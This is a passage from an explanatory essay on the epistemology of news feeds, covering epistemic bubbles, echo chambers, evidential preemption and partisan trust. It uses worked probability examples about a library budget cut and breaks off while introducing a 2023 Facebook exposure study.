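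Croce and Piazza (2021), in *Consuming Fake News*, side with Miller and Record and recommend a wider information diet. They also use Goldberg's inference from silence, arguing that if the mainstream media do not report a dramatic story, that is evidence against it. In reply, Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, cites research showing that corrections usually improve people's beliefs only partly and that the improvement soon fades. He also notes that American news organisations often repeat politicians' false claims for the sake of balance.

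This research is evidence against relying on mainstream news to correct falsehoods that people have already absorbed. It has much less bearing on omissions, because a voter whose feed never mentioned the library cuts can learn about them from a newspaper without first giving up a false belief. But an evening bulletin is unlikely to mention a city library, so Miller and Record's light checks work best for major national stories. For many local stories, a user without a local paper may have to suspend judgment.

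If individuals can do only so much, responsibility may lie elsewhere. Millar compares social media to a region with cars but no traffic laws, where it would make more sense to blame the state than the drivers for crashes. Pavličić Cerović and Nedeljković (2025), in *It's not just the Web, It's the Spider as well*, agree that users cannot check everything, but doubt that outside fact-checkers would do much better. They point out that fact-checkers lack clear criteria for choosing which claims to check and tend to disagree about ambiguous ones. They would prioritize education over changes to the technology.

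### Reading across the political spectrum

Worsnip defends a more specific duty, which would apply even without algorithms. He argues that it is wrong to get news only, or overwhelmingly, from outlets that share one's politics, because outlets that report no falsehoods still choose what to report.

Some selection is unavoidable and legitimate. An editor who thinks a distant bombing matters more than a local road accident will lead with the bombing, and critics may dispute the editor's values without calling the choice biased. The choice is biased if the editor plays down a story because it is inconvenient for the paper's politics. Worsnip gives examples from Britain after the Brexit vote, when left-leaning papers put the fall of the pound on the front page but mostly left its later recovery to the business section, while right-wing papers omitted news that made leaving the European Union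 look bad. His argument requires only that all outlets do this to some significant degree, not that they do it equally. It also requires that readers cannot correct for stories they never saw.

Worsnip considers the simpler advice to read only unbiased outlets. If "unbiased" means accurate, people will follow the advice by choosing outlets that agree with them, since everyone thinks their own views are true. If it means giving every side equal treatment, the advice rewards outlets that present settled questions as open.

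The best objection comes from Jennifer Lackey's *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology*, which discusses the complaint that Trump watched only Fox News and similar sources. Lackey argues that the problem was relying on an unreliable source, not relying on a single one. Napolitano's *Echo Chambers* reports that Lackey also thinks people with limited time may do better to concentrate on a few sources chosen for their reliability. Suppose a reader has time for 20 reports a week, and one paper gets 95% of its reports right while its rival gets 80% right. Reading only the better paper gives the reader 19 accurate reports and one false one. Splitting the time equally gives 17.5 accurate reports and 2.5 false ones, even before subtracting stories that appear in both. Reading both is then worthwhile only if the stories the better paper leaves out are important enough to make up for the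 loss.

Worsnip anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has to read an outlet they are justified in considering factually unreliable. But this exemption revives the problem he found with reading only accurate outlets, because partisans tend to think the other side's outlets are unreliable. He suspects they exaggerate the unreliability, and reports that he rarely finds plain factual errors on the Fox News website, but one reader's occasional visits are not much evidence.

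Worsnip's better reply is that people cannot be confident that their favourite outlet omits little unless they compare it with others. Lackey's reader needs this comparison too, since an accurate source can still have poor coverage. The reply supports a smaller duty than the one Worsnip defends, to test one's sources from time to time rather than divide one's reading permanently. He suggests subscribing to the daily emails of a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper for two weeks and noting which stories only one of them covers. Users could also compare their feeds with a newspaper's front page, though they would need to repeat the test more often because a company can change its ranking at any time.

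## Epistemic bubbles: when relevant voices are left out

An epistemic bubble is a network of sources that leaves serious gaps in what people see, and a filter bubble is one that automated personalisation produces. Comparing a feed with a newspaper's front page can show users what the feed leaves out. Concern about such gaps is older than social media.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted the "Daily Me", a newspaper in which readers would choose everything in advance. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether this would be good for democracy. *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an extract from the book, sets out four dangers he saw for society if people hear mostly one set of views: they become more entrenched in what they already think, falsehoods spread, extremism grows, and people find it harder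 to work together on shared problems.

Sunstein's main mechanism is group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it. He gives two explanations. First, a group that leans against gun control will hear many arguments against it and only a few weak ones in favour. Second, its members want the others to think well of them, so they move towards the dominant position. Sunstein thinks merely hearing other people's views can have this effect, so people who read a feed and never reply could also polarize.

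Sunstein (2018), in an essay for Facebook, describes an experiment he ran with colleagues in Colorado. They put about 60 people into groups of roughly six, each made up of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a treaty on global warming. Members wrote down their opinions anonymously before and after 15 minutes of discussion, and in almost every group those opinions became more extreme. The conservatives, for example, began neutral on the treaty and ended strongly opposed to it.

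Sunstein believes social media constantly repeats this experiment, but that is an analogy. The participants talked in small groups, whereas many feed users only read. The experiment also had no mixed groups, so it cannot separate the effect of like-minded company from the effect of discussion itself.

Sunstein's claims are more cautious than his reputation suggests. He grants that information cocoons are "as old as human history" and that polarization helped the antislavery and civil rights movements. In *#Republic*, his 2017 book on social media, he adds that his central claims concern what a democracy needs and are not empirical. These needs, in his view, include shared experiences and chance encounters with material that people did not choose.

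The reader of a Daily Me at least makes the choices. By 2011 software was making many of them, and Pariser, in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from that year's *The Filter Bubble*, argues that this introduced three new features:

- **Personal:** each user is alone in the bubble, whereas viewers of a golf channel have other viewers to share it with.
- **Invisible:** Google does not tell users who it thinks they are or why it chose their results, so they may assume that the results are unbiased.
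- **Involuntary:** people who turn on Fox News have chosen a filter and can guess how it leans, but personalised filters come to users unasked.

Pariser probably overstates how alone users are, since feeds predict the tastes of large groups better than those of one person. The invisibility of the filtering matters more to whether users' beliefs are justified, because people cannot correct for a slant they do not know about.

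### Gaps in a network of reliable people

Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as any "social epistemic structure which has inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Coverage here means coverage-reliability, the chance that a relevant truth would have reached the person. "Omission" distinguishes bubbles, whose members have not heard the missing voices, from networks whose members have learned to distrust outsiders.

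Nguyen imagines someone whose social network consists entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who post about opera, ballet and avant-garde art. This person would hear all about the New York art scene, but might miss important developments in rap, or the fact that the country was "slowly sliding into fascism". Every professor is a good source, so the gaps come from who is in the network. The same gaps could appear even if the professors had different political views, because a network can leave out whole subjects as well as opinions.

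Epistemic bubbles can form without anyone intending it. People add friends on Facebook because they like them or find them funny, and then get their news from those friends. Friends tend to be similar, so they tend to miss the same things. Censorship can also produce a bubble, as can moving to a neighbourhood of like-minded people. Nguyen treats filter bubbles as one kind of epistemic bubble.

### False corroboration

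Bubbles can also make people too confident in what they do hear. Agreement is often a good reason to become more confident, but Nguyen argues that inside a bubble it may not be.

Suppose a user is 50% confident that the council has cut the library budget, and then sees ten posts reporting a cut. The ten authors reached their views independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Goldman's ratio therefore gives each post a weight of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and together the ten posts multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times:

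odds of a cut = 1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

The user should now be about 98% confident, even though each author is only a little better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the feed shows this user only posts that criticise the council, because the user has liked such posts before. Of 1,000 people who post about the budget, about 600 will report a cut if there was one, and about 400 if there wasn't. Either way, the feed can easily show the user ten posts reporting a cut. The user is like the party guest who hears only from economists selected to say yes, and should remain 50% confident that there was a cut.

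Nguyen describes a person who believes the Paleo diet is best and gathers a circle of trusted people because they believe it too. Their agreement about the diet should count for little, even if each of them worked it out alone. This differs from the problem of disciples who repeat whatever an expert says. The circle's agreement about something unrelated to how they were chosen, such as the library, could still count.

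Real feeds are more likely to favour some posts than to exclude the rest. The table shows the user's justified confidence after seeing ten posts that report a cut, assuming many posts are available on both sides.

| How strongly the feed favours posts reporting a cut | Justified confidence after ten of them |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 98% |
| 4 times as likely to show them | 84% |
| 10 times as likely to show them | 68% |
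| Shows nothing else | 50% |

A dissenting post that gets through a slanted feed deserves extra weight. If the feed favours reports of a cut by ten to one, a user who sees nine posts reporting a cut and one denying it should be slightly less than 50% confident that the cut is real. In an unslanted feed, the same ten posts would justify 96% confidence.

Users can make these corrections only if they know which way the feed leans and roughly how much. They cannot assume that it favours agreement, since X's feed favoured posts that clashed with users' values. A user whose feed over-represents opponents should give more weight to the agreement that appears. Users who cannot see how the filter works do not know which row of the table applies to them.

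### Whether a bubble can be good

By Nguyen's definition, every bubble is defective because its coverage is inadequate. This leaves open whether a closed network of like-minded sources is bad in itself. To avoid prejudging that question, Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, defines a bubble neutrally as an enclosed network that keeps repeating the views it endorses, while dissenting views are absent or ignored.

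Lackey, who defended relying on a few reliable sources, argues in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* that an epistemic bubble is not a problem in itself either. She has to answer the objections that bubbles lack diversity and that their members' opinions are not independent.

The defence of limited diversity is that hearing more views can do harm. Sheeks illustrates this with Pizzagate, the false conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant was the site of a child-trafficking ring. Someone who knows the theory is false and listens carefully to its supporters might be persuaded, might suspend judgment, or might go on rejecting it. In the first two cases the person loses a true belief, and in the third they gain nothing. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl concludes that people in a bubble whose members endorse only truths have no epistemic reason to look outside it.

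The Pizzagate case is persuasive because the listener already knows that the story is false. It also involves keeping out a falsehood, whereas the person who followed the aesthetics professors was missing truths. Napolitano suggests that people could choose a bubble that adequately covers the subjects they consider relevant. Nguyen would not call that a bubble, so they disagree partly about what the word means. But Napolitano's suggestion does not help with subjects that people wrongly consider irrelevant or have never heard of, which are the ones their bubble is most likely to leave out.

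On independence, Lackey replies that people who share a story rarely follow its source blindly. They judge how trustworthy the source is, watch for reasons to doubt the story, and take responsibility for what they repeat, so their agreement is some evidence that the story is true.

This is a good answer to the charge of copying, but it does not address selection. The ten authors who reported a library cut were independent, yet their agreement was no evidence of one, because the feed was certain to find ten like them. A bubble made up of careful people can still mislead them about how widely other careful people agree.

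Sheeks's objection is different. A bubble may in fact spread only truths, but a person deciding whether to stay in it needs to be justified in believing that it does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to stay in a bubble only if one is justified in believing that it is a good guide to the truth.
2. To be justified in believing this, one has to check, either by reconsidering the views the bubble leaves out or by comparing it with other networks.
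3. In a bubble, dissenting views are absent or ignored.
4. Someone who seriously considers those views is no longer ignoring them, and so has left the bubble.
5. So it is never rational to stay in a bubble.

Fantl's defenders might reply that there is more fake news outside a bubble than inside it. Sheeks answers that nobody can know this without looking outside the bubble, and that fake news can also start inside one. People in real political bubbles also take positions on issues from climate change to abortion, and are unlikely to be right about all of them.

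Someone might instead inspect a bubble from outside, find it accurate, and then join. Sheeks replies that bubbles change. Members who correctly accept human-caused climate change might later start to claim that everyone in rural Southern Appalachia is an uneducated bigot, and they would have trouble finding out that this was false.

This reply sets too high a standard for justification. Sheeks points out that nothing guarantees a bubble will stay accurate, but justification rarely requires a guarantee. Suppose a reader checks a group of sources thoroughly and finds them good, and there is a 1% chance each month that they go bad. After six months, there is a 94% chance that they are still good, and the reader can reasonably rely on them without checking again. If the monthly chance were 20%, perhaps because a company kept changing its ranking, the chance that they were still good after six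 months would be only 26%.

So Sheeks establishes that people should check their bubbles, and more often if the bubbles are unstable, but not that they should never live in one between checks. This requirement is lighter than "leaving" suggests, because Sheeks counts people as having left a bubble as soon as they take dissenting views seriously, even if they keep all their beliefs. It is close to the periodic test of one's sources that survived from Worsnip's argument. It is also hard to apply to Pariser's invisible bubbles, since Sheeks addresses people who have reason to think they are in a bubble.

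### Whether exposure bursts a bubble

Nguyen expects an epistemic bubble to burst easily if a user looks outside it. Nobody has taught its members to distrust outsiders, so they should accept the missing information when they meet it. He therefore blames people who get all their news from Facebook for epistemic laziness.

False corroboration makes an epistemic bubble harder to correct by exposing people to what they missed. Suppose the library user took the ten selected posts at face value and is now 98% confident of a cut. A post denying the cut, from an author who is also right 60% of the time, would lower that confidence only to 97%, while a report from a source that is right 99% of the time would lower it to 37%. Exposure therefore works quickly if the missing item is strong evidence, but if it is weak, the user also has to learn that the feed selected the earlier posts.

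Users of a ranked feed may not get the exposure they ask for, because the ranking can leave out posts from an account they have just followed.

Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, adds that people may see the information they were missing and still not understand it. Even "There is milk in the fridge" could mean that there is enough for a latte or that someone has spilled milk on the shelf. Listeners work out which from what they know about the speaker and the situation. People in the same bubble share much of this background, which people outside it often lack.

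Pollock calls this problem contextual discordance. Sometimes the reader lacks the necessary background or can't tell which background applies. If a philosopher who also climbs posts about having solved a problem after weeks of work, some followers will think of a research paper and others of a boulder. In conversation, a listener could ask which one the speaker meant. Online, posts are short, tone of voice is often missing, and nobody has time to look into everyone whose posts they read.

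A post about the library could be misread in the same way. Suppose a campaigner writes that the council has held funding flat for a third year. Other campaigners know that prices have been rising by 3% a year, so the money now buys about 8% less. A user who has never followed council finances might take the post as proof that there was no cut. This user would have seen the missing information and still drawn the wrong conclusion, without being lazy or distrustful.

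Pollock considers asking platforms to add context, such as by placing related posts together, but doubts that they could supply enough. She proposes counting information as inside a person's bubble only to the degree that the person can interpret it correctly. Following climate scientists would then be only a small step towards bringing their research into the bubble. On this view, bubbles are "elastic", and people can stretch them gradually by building up shared background but can never leave them.

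This changes the word's meaning. If everyone is always in a bubble, being in one is no longer a fault, and people need another way to say that a particular network leaves out too much. Nguyen's version is more useful for that purpose, because a network can adequately cover the library budget even if its members will never fully understand municipal finance.

Pollock's argument also applies better to activists and specialists, who often write for people who share their background, than to reporters, who write for strangers and usually explain what a reader needs to know. Most readers would correct their mistake at once if they read in a news story that the library could afford 8% fewer books and staff hours. Nguyen is therefore roughly right about plainly reported facts, provided the evidence is strong and the filter lets it through. He is too optimistic about exposure to unfamiliar people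 and their posts, which is mostly what a social feed can offer.

Pollock means her criticism to be mild, since Nguyen's main point is that bubbles are easier to escape than networks built on distrust. But she thinks he underrates what bubbles can explain. Nguyen argues that gaps in coverage cannot account for people who still deny climate change after meeting overwhelming evidence for it. Pollock agrees that bubbles are not the whole explanation, but suggests that some people who appear to reject evidence have misunderstood it. The user who misread the post about flat funding would probably accept that funding had been cut once someone explained the effect of inflation, unlike a user who understood the post but dismissed it because of who wrote it.

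## Echo chambers: when outside voices are distrusted

People who dismiss an accurate post because of who wrote it may be in an echo chamber, a community whose shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders and over-trust insiders. Members of an echo chamber, unlike people in an epistemic bubble, can hear the other side every day without changing their minds.

### From enclosed media to misplaced trust

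The best-known definition comes from *Echo Chamber* (2008), in which Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied the radio host Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and other conservative American media. They defined an echo chamber as a "bounded, enclosed media space" that can amplify the messages delivered inside it and protect them from rebuttal. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, which left his listeners with few other sources to trust. He also gave them a private vocabulary and explained opposing views in ways that made the people who held those views look dishonest.

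The word "enclosed" suggests that listeners heard nothing else, but Jamieson and Cappella found that their beliefs could survive frequent contact with opposing views. Nguyen therefore revised the definition to put trust at its centre. In his version, an echo chamber has three parts:

- **A gap in trust:** members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders.
- **Discrediting:** the community creates this gap by attributing some fault to outsiders, such as dishonesty or incompetence, while inflating the credentials of insiders.
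- **Core beliefs:** people must share certain beliefs to belong, and some of these beliefs support the gap.

An echo chamber's core beliefs keep it stable. Insiders say that outsiders lie, so members discount what outsiders say, and nobody the members trust ever contradicts the insiders. Nguyen thinks he has seen echo chambers form around diets, child-rearing, liberal activism and CrossFit as well as right-wing politics.

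His main example is an online forum that promoted Pizzagate. One of its members, Edgar Welch, went into the pizza restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other members decided that he was a paid actor and that the conspiracy must be powerful enough to stage the whole event. This is false corroboration in reverse, since they treated independent witnesses as if one hidden source controlled them all.

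### Warnings about what outsiders will say

A speaker can also weaken evidence before the audience hears it. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) analyses statements of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes one of Begby's examples, from the television host Bill O'Reilly. In 2015 O'Reilly told viewers that wages had fallen under President Obama. He warned that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, and said the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business.

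Begby argues that listeners can be rational to accept such a warning. If they have good reason to believe a speaker's claim, they also have good reason to think the speaker has considered the evidence on both sides. The warning shows that the speaker knows what opponents will say and still disagrees, so when opponents say it, listeners can assume the speaker has already allowed for it. Listeners also expected to hear it, and expected evidence usually changes people's minds less than surprising evidence does.

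Suppose a radio host says the council has cut the library budget and warns that the local paper will deny it. Leaving the warning aside, a listener is 80% confident that there was a cut. How a denial should affect that confidence depends on what the listener thinks of the paper.

| Listener's view of the paper | Chance it denies a cut that happened | Chance it denies a cut that did not happen | Confidence in the cut after a denial |
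|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| Defends the council whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 90% |

If the listener thinks the paper is fairly reliable, the warning does not protect the host's claim. Once the listener is sure that a denial is coming, their confidence should fall to 57% immediately, and should not change again when they read it. Butzer therefore objects that the warning only changes when the listener takes the disagreement into account. He thinks listeners can disregard the other side only if they already had good grounds to trust the speaker more. A law professor's claim about a Supreme Court ruling can reasonably outweigh what people in a bar say, but not what equally expert professors say.

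In reply to similar criticism, Begby argues that warnings are most powerful when the listener has reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the opponent. Butzer answers that disagreement from an apparently sincere opponent is still evidence, even if weak.

Butzer is right about bare warnings. But the host could also explain why the paper will deny the cut, perhaps by saying that it depends on the council's advertising. This explanation is new testimony about the paper, and if listeners have good reason to believe it, they should move from the first row of the table to the second. Begby calls this discrediting the source, and Butzer deliberately does not discuss it. It is probably the more important technique in an echo chamber, because the core beliefs supply explanations of this kind.

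A successful prediction may also make the host seem more trustworthy. Nguyen, following Begby, thinks it gives followers some reason to trust the host more. This reason is usually weak, because a dishonest host could just as easily predict that the council's allies would defend the council.

### How a denial can raise confidence

In the last row of the table, exposure to the other side backfires. Someone is 80% sure of a claim and thinks outsiders are right about such claims only 30% of the time. Of 100 claims like this one, the person expects 80 to be true and 20 to be false. Outsiders would deny 56 of the true claims (70% of 80) and 6 of the false ones (30% of 20). So 56 of the 62 claims that they deny are true, and a denial should raise the person's confidence to about 90%. In terms of odds:

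odds after the denial = (0.80 ÷ 0.20) × (0.70 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 9.3 to 1

A second, independent denial would raise the person's confidence to about 96%. If an outsider agreed with the claim, their confidence should drop to 63%.

The arithmetic is sound, so any mistake must be in the assumption that outsiders are right only 30% of the time. A denial raises a person's confidence only if they think outsiders are wrong more often than right. If they thought outsiders were right 50% of the time, a denial would leave their confidence at 80%, so exposure would be useless but not harmful. At 60%, a denial would lower their confidence to 73%. Ignorance alone would not make outsiders wrong 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. They would have to be lying or systematically making the same mistakes.

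### Whether it is rational to trust one's own side

In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby (2022) argues that people can come to deeply distrust outsiders without reasoning badly. Everyone has to decide whose opinions to take seriously, and they can only start from what they already believe. Someone with a justified belief should expect people who share it to be better informed, on average, than people who reject it. People who keep agreeing with them about guns, abortion and immigration earn more trust, while those who keep disagreeing may become what Begby calls "anti-peers", whose support for a view is a reason to reject it.

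A few disagreements can be enough to make a person distrust outsiders. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance that outsiders are right 70% of the time and a 50% chance that they are right only 30% of the time. The person is 80% sure of each of several unrelated claims, and outsiders deny them one after another. The first denial leaves confidence in that claim at 80%, but it raises the probability that outsiders are unreliable to 62%. After five denials, this probability is 92%. When outsiders deny a sixth claim, the person's confidence in it should rise from 80% to 89%.

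Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, defends some partisan trust on the basis of shared values. If others agree with someone on many moral questions, they are good judges of such questions by that person's standards, so it makes sense to give their word more weight. Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, extends this to facts, arguing that people with shared values have less reason to deceive each other and that many factual disputes, such as those over vaccines or nuclear power, partly involve values. The case for trusting people with shared values is plausible for moral advice and for judging which risks matter, but much less so for questions such as whether the council cut a budget by 8%.

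Levy uses a subjective notion of rationality. If all the available evidence points to the butler, a detective should believe the butler did it, even if someone planted the evidence. In the same way, members of an echo chamber can respond correctly to misleading evidence about whom to trust.

He also rejects the worry that members will drive each other's confidence ever higher. Once a member expects the others to agree, their agreement adds little to that member's confidence, and an outsider's expected denial likewise reduces it little. This is a good reply to the worry about members, as long as they don't count the same agreement twice. It is less reassuring about outsiders, because the person in the backfire example had thought the denial 62% likely and it still raised their confidence by ten points.

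Critics object that this way of assigning trust is circular. As Napolitano explains, members of a climate-denying echo chamber reject a scientist's testimony because the scientist believes in climate change, which is the question in dispute. In the example of the six denials, the person ended up almost certain that outsiders were unreliable without checking a single claim. An outsider who began 80% sure of the opposite claims could reach the same verdict about the person by the same reasoning. Napolitano notes that defending partisan trust seems to require contentious assumptions about how subjective rationality is.

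Begby accepts that this process can be bad for society, but thinks individuals in a hostile political environment may have no better policy. That seems too pessimistic, because partisans can sometimes test outsiders on questions whose answers later become obvious, as Goldman suggested doing with experts. For example, if the local paper reports that the library will close on Saturdays, anyone can go there on a Saturday and check. Partisans who could easily make such checks but never do are much like feed users who never open a newspaper.

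Yuval Avnur's objection concerns motivated reasoning, in which people's interests and wishes affect how they use their evidence. In Scripps College's *In the Media*, he distinguishes two ways an echo chamber can bias people, by changing what information they see or by changing how they process it, and regards the second as the bigger problem. Napolitano summarises the argument he builds on this:

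1. Echo chambers, even reliable ones, strengthen people's tendency towards motivated reasoning.
2. If motivated reasoning has probably influenced a belief, that is a reason to doubt the belief, and so removes some of its justification.
3. So forming a belief in an echo chamber removes some of its justification.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and Levy disputes the evidence for it. He cites work suggesting that earlier studies mistook the effect of people's prior beliefs for motivated reasoning. Begby takes a middle position. He allows that social pressure and wishful thinking may also contribute, and that it may be impossible to tell which process produced a particular belief. This uncertainty helps Avnur somewhat, since he needs to show only that the influence is probable. But the defeater is partial, so someone with strong independent evidence could still be justified.

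### Harmless groups that fit the definition

If selective trust can be rational, being in an echo chamber may not be bad. Carey and Ventham go further in *There is no fresh air* (2025), arguing that people cannot avoid echo chambers and need them. They find four features in existing definitions: a social or epistemic group, a shared core belief, repetition that reinforces the belief, and manipulation of trust in its favour. They show that ordinary groups have all four.

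Their first example is a university chemistry department. Its members believe in the value of science, reinforce that belief through their daily work, and may explain away a student's doubts by saying the student fell for clickbait videos. Another is a local LGBT group, which treats people hostile to equality as unreliable. Even the customers of a corner shop are an example. If a man walks in and announces that money isn't real, they will laugh about him later, which reinforces their shared belief that money is real.

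Carey and Ventham think groups like these have to take some things for granted. They cite a 1944 American sabotage manual that advised agents to disrupt organisations by haggling over wording and reopening decisions from the last meeting. Someone determined to avoid every echo chamber could disrupt a group in much the same way.

Christopher Ranalli and Finlay Malcom argue that echo chambers are always epistemically bad for their members, even when the members' beliefs are true, because they keep members from engaging seriously with objections. Carey and Ventham reply that a person outside one echo chamber will be inside others, so we cannot assume that this person has better opportunities to learn.

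A medical profession that discredits quacks is a harder case for the definition than the corner shop, whose customers hardly form a community that people join by agreeing about money. Doctors trust other doctors far more than they trust people who sell miracle cures. They publicly describe the sellers as incompetent or dishonest, and it is hard to become a doctor while rejecting the methods medicine uses to tell good treatments from bad ones. The profession therefore meets all three parts of Nguyen's definition, yet its distrust benefits patients.

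The difference is that doctors' distrust can respond to evidence. If a quack's herbal remedy worked in well-run trials, doctors should start to prescribe it. To the extent that they would, their distrust depends on the quack's record. Nguyen recognises this difference elsewhere in his article, where he describes echo chambers as discrediting people merely for being outsiders, regardless of their merit. He also observes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. But his three-part definition does not require that the distrust disregard merit.

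A narrower definition would have to add that members' distrust does not depend on how reliable outsiders prove to be. It should probably also require the distrust to extend beyond the subject on which outsiders have a poor record. Doctors who ignore a quack's views on cancer, for example, can still believe the quack's account of a council meeting. The Pizzagate forum is still an echo chamber on this definition, because its members treated even a sympathiser's inspection of the restaurant as evidence of a plot.

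The narrower definition is harder to apply because it depends on how members would react to evidence they may never have seen. Their responsiveness to evidence also comes in degrees and can vary by topic. Members of a profession can be open-minded about drugs but not about their own fees. Carey and Ventham would rather drop the concept and ask when people should trust each other. That question is more basic, but the term "echo chamber" is still useful for communities whose shared beliefs keep members from discovering that their trust is misplaced.

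### Escape and blame

Nguyen blames people who build echo chambers, and often those who give up a wide range of sources for the comfort of an echo chamber. He is more lenient towards people who grow up inside one. He imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to the same echo chamber. It is reasonable for a child to trust these people. The teenager therefore learns reasons to distrust outsiders before meeting any, and may later investigate new sources energetically but reject them for what look like good reasons.

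The philosopher Quassim Cassam instead describes Oliver, an imaginary believer in a 9/11 conspiracy, and attributes his errors to gullibility and other intellectual vices. Nguyen accepts that some believers are like Oliver, but argues that in an echo chamber, good intellectual habits can also lead to error. The teenager has what Millar would call the excuse of ignorance.

Adults who join an echo chamber may have part of this excuse too. Levy points out that people sometimes join because they judge a group reliable on one subject, even though they know it spreads nonsense about other subjects. They underestimate how much the group's apparent agreement will sway them. He thinks they can sometimes protect themselves by looking elsewhere before they join.

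Leaving an echo chamber is difficult because members judge each new piece of evidence by the beliefs they already have. If the teenager had encountered a wider range of sources first, the echo chamber's claims would probably have looked suspicious. The order in which evidence arrives should not matter. A perfect reasoner could reassess all the evidence together each time something new came in, but nobody remembers where they learned most of what they believe.

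Nguyen's solution is a "social epistemic reboot", in which a member of the echo chamber temporarily suspends all beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and starts again by giving every source the same tentative trust. Descartes also proposed starting over, but he demanded certainty and would not rely on other people. Nguyen admits that his version may be psychologically impossible and that members seldom have a reason to try it, since they already have an explanation from the echo chamber for everything they hear.

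Nguyen's evidence that people can escape an echo chamber is the story of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father prepared Black from childhood to lead the movement. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually abandoned white nationalism and spent years building a new view of the world. Nguyen concludes that people must trust an outsider before outside evidence can persuade them. One case cannot show how often this succeeds, or whether the shunning also played a part.

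### What a ranking system can add to distrust

Showing people more opposing posts will not fix an echo chamber. A ranking system can still affect distrust because it influences which outsiders people see and how those outsiders appear.

Carey and Ventham describe Mary, who gets most of her news from friends on social media. A friend shares an article criticising a politician Mary likes, and she sees the friend's scorn and a string of mocking comments before she can open it. The article has reached her, but she is already inclined to reject it. Carey and Ventham note that an algorithm can itself give a view undue credit or discredit. It might show Mary the friend's mocking post instead of the article, or put the most scornful comments at the top.

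A feed can also make users distrust outsiders by omitting many of their accurate posts, even if the users check everything they see. Suppose outsiders publish 1,000 posts, of which 700 are accurate. A feed shows a user 10% of the accurate posts and 50% of the inaccurate ones, because mistakes attract more mockery and therefore more replies. The user sees 70 accurate posts and 150 inaccurate ones. Someone who checked all 220 would conclude that outsiders are right only 32% of the time, which is low enough for their denials to backfire. The percentages are invented, but engagement ranking could plausibly have this effect, since X's feed already favours posts that clash with users' values.

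Levy thinks the remedy is to give people better evidence about whom to trust. One suggestion, from a researcher named Oprea in Nieman Lab's *This study shows how people reason their way through echo chambers* (2021), is to show how often a person making a big claim online has been wrong. But somebody has to keep the score, and members who distrust that person will see an insider's poor score as just another outsider's denial. These scores would work better for claims that members can check themselves, such as a predicted closing date for the library.

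A platform could also stop favouring outsiders' worst posts, which would not require members to trust a scorekeeper. This might keep the feed from adding to distrust, but it would not repair distrust that members learned from their families or talk radio. Researchers also cannot detect an echo chamber just by measuring exposure, because people can read the same site and trust it to very different degrees. For this reason, Nguyen criticises studies that cite liberals and conservatives visiting the same news sites as evidence that echo chambers do not exist.

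## How narrow people's news exposure is in practice

Records of what people see can at least show whether most of a person's news comes from one side. Published studies have reached different conclusions even on this narrower question.

### Why the studies disagree

*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 129 studies to examine why researchers disagree about whether echo chambers and filter bubbles exist and what effects they have.

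Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Studies of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, and computational studies of large datasets often found echo chambers. Studies of the content people saw and surveys of all the media they used tended not to find them.

Suppose a user's feed shows 20 posts about the council budget, 12 of them from the user's own political side. The user reposts five, all from that side, and then watches a television bulletin that gives both sides equal time. A researcher who maps reposts will find that 100% of this user's connections are like-minded. A researcher who records the feed will get 60%, and a survey that includes television will give a lower figure still. Although all three figures are correct, only the first suggests an echo chamber.

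The number of studies that found echo chambers is therefore a poor measure of how common they are, because it depends partly on how many researchers chose each method. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the research concentrates on the United States and want more of it in countries with several large parties.

Most of the research also measures the balance between political sides rather than coverage, because nobody has a list of all the relevant truths a feed could have included.

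### What is offered, opened and preferred

A person's news can narrow at several points. The system selects stories from a larger pool, and the person opens some of those it selects. The person might have chosen differently without the system. The figures below are invented and describe one user.

| Political stories | Share from the user's own side |
|---|---|
| Posted by accounts the user follows | 60% |
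| Offered by the feed | 50% |
| Opened by the user | 80% |
| Preferred, if the user picked from the whole pool | 70% |

This feed makes the user's news more varied than it would otherwise be. But a researcher with only the click record would see the 80% and might blame the feed for it.

Preferences are the hardest of these to measure. Researchers can ask people what they want to see, but people may describe the reader they would like to be. The system may also have shaped their preferences, for example by suggesting accounts that they then followed.

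In a simple filter bubble, the system works out what users agree with and gives them more of it. Its recommendations should then be more one-sided than the available content, and probably more one-sided than what users would pick for themselves. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated such a system with 500 artificial users in *Segregation Before Polarization*. When it recommended the posts closest to each user's current opinion, the users first separated into like-minded clusters, and then their opinions moved apart. The simulation shows that such a system could have this effect, but it doesn't test whether real platforms work this way.

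### Facebook and Google

Two large studies from 2023 distinguished the news platforms showed people from the news people opened. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues used aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They compared the political news users could have seen, because a friend, Page or Group had posted it, with the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they clicked, shared or otherwise engaged with.

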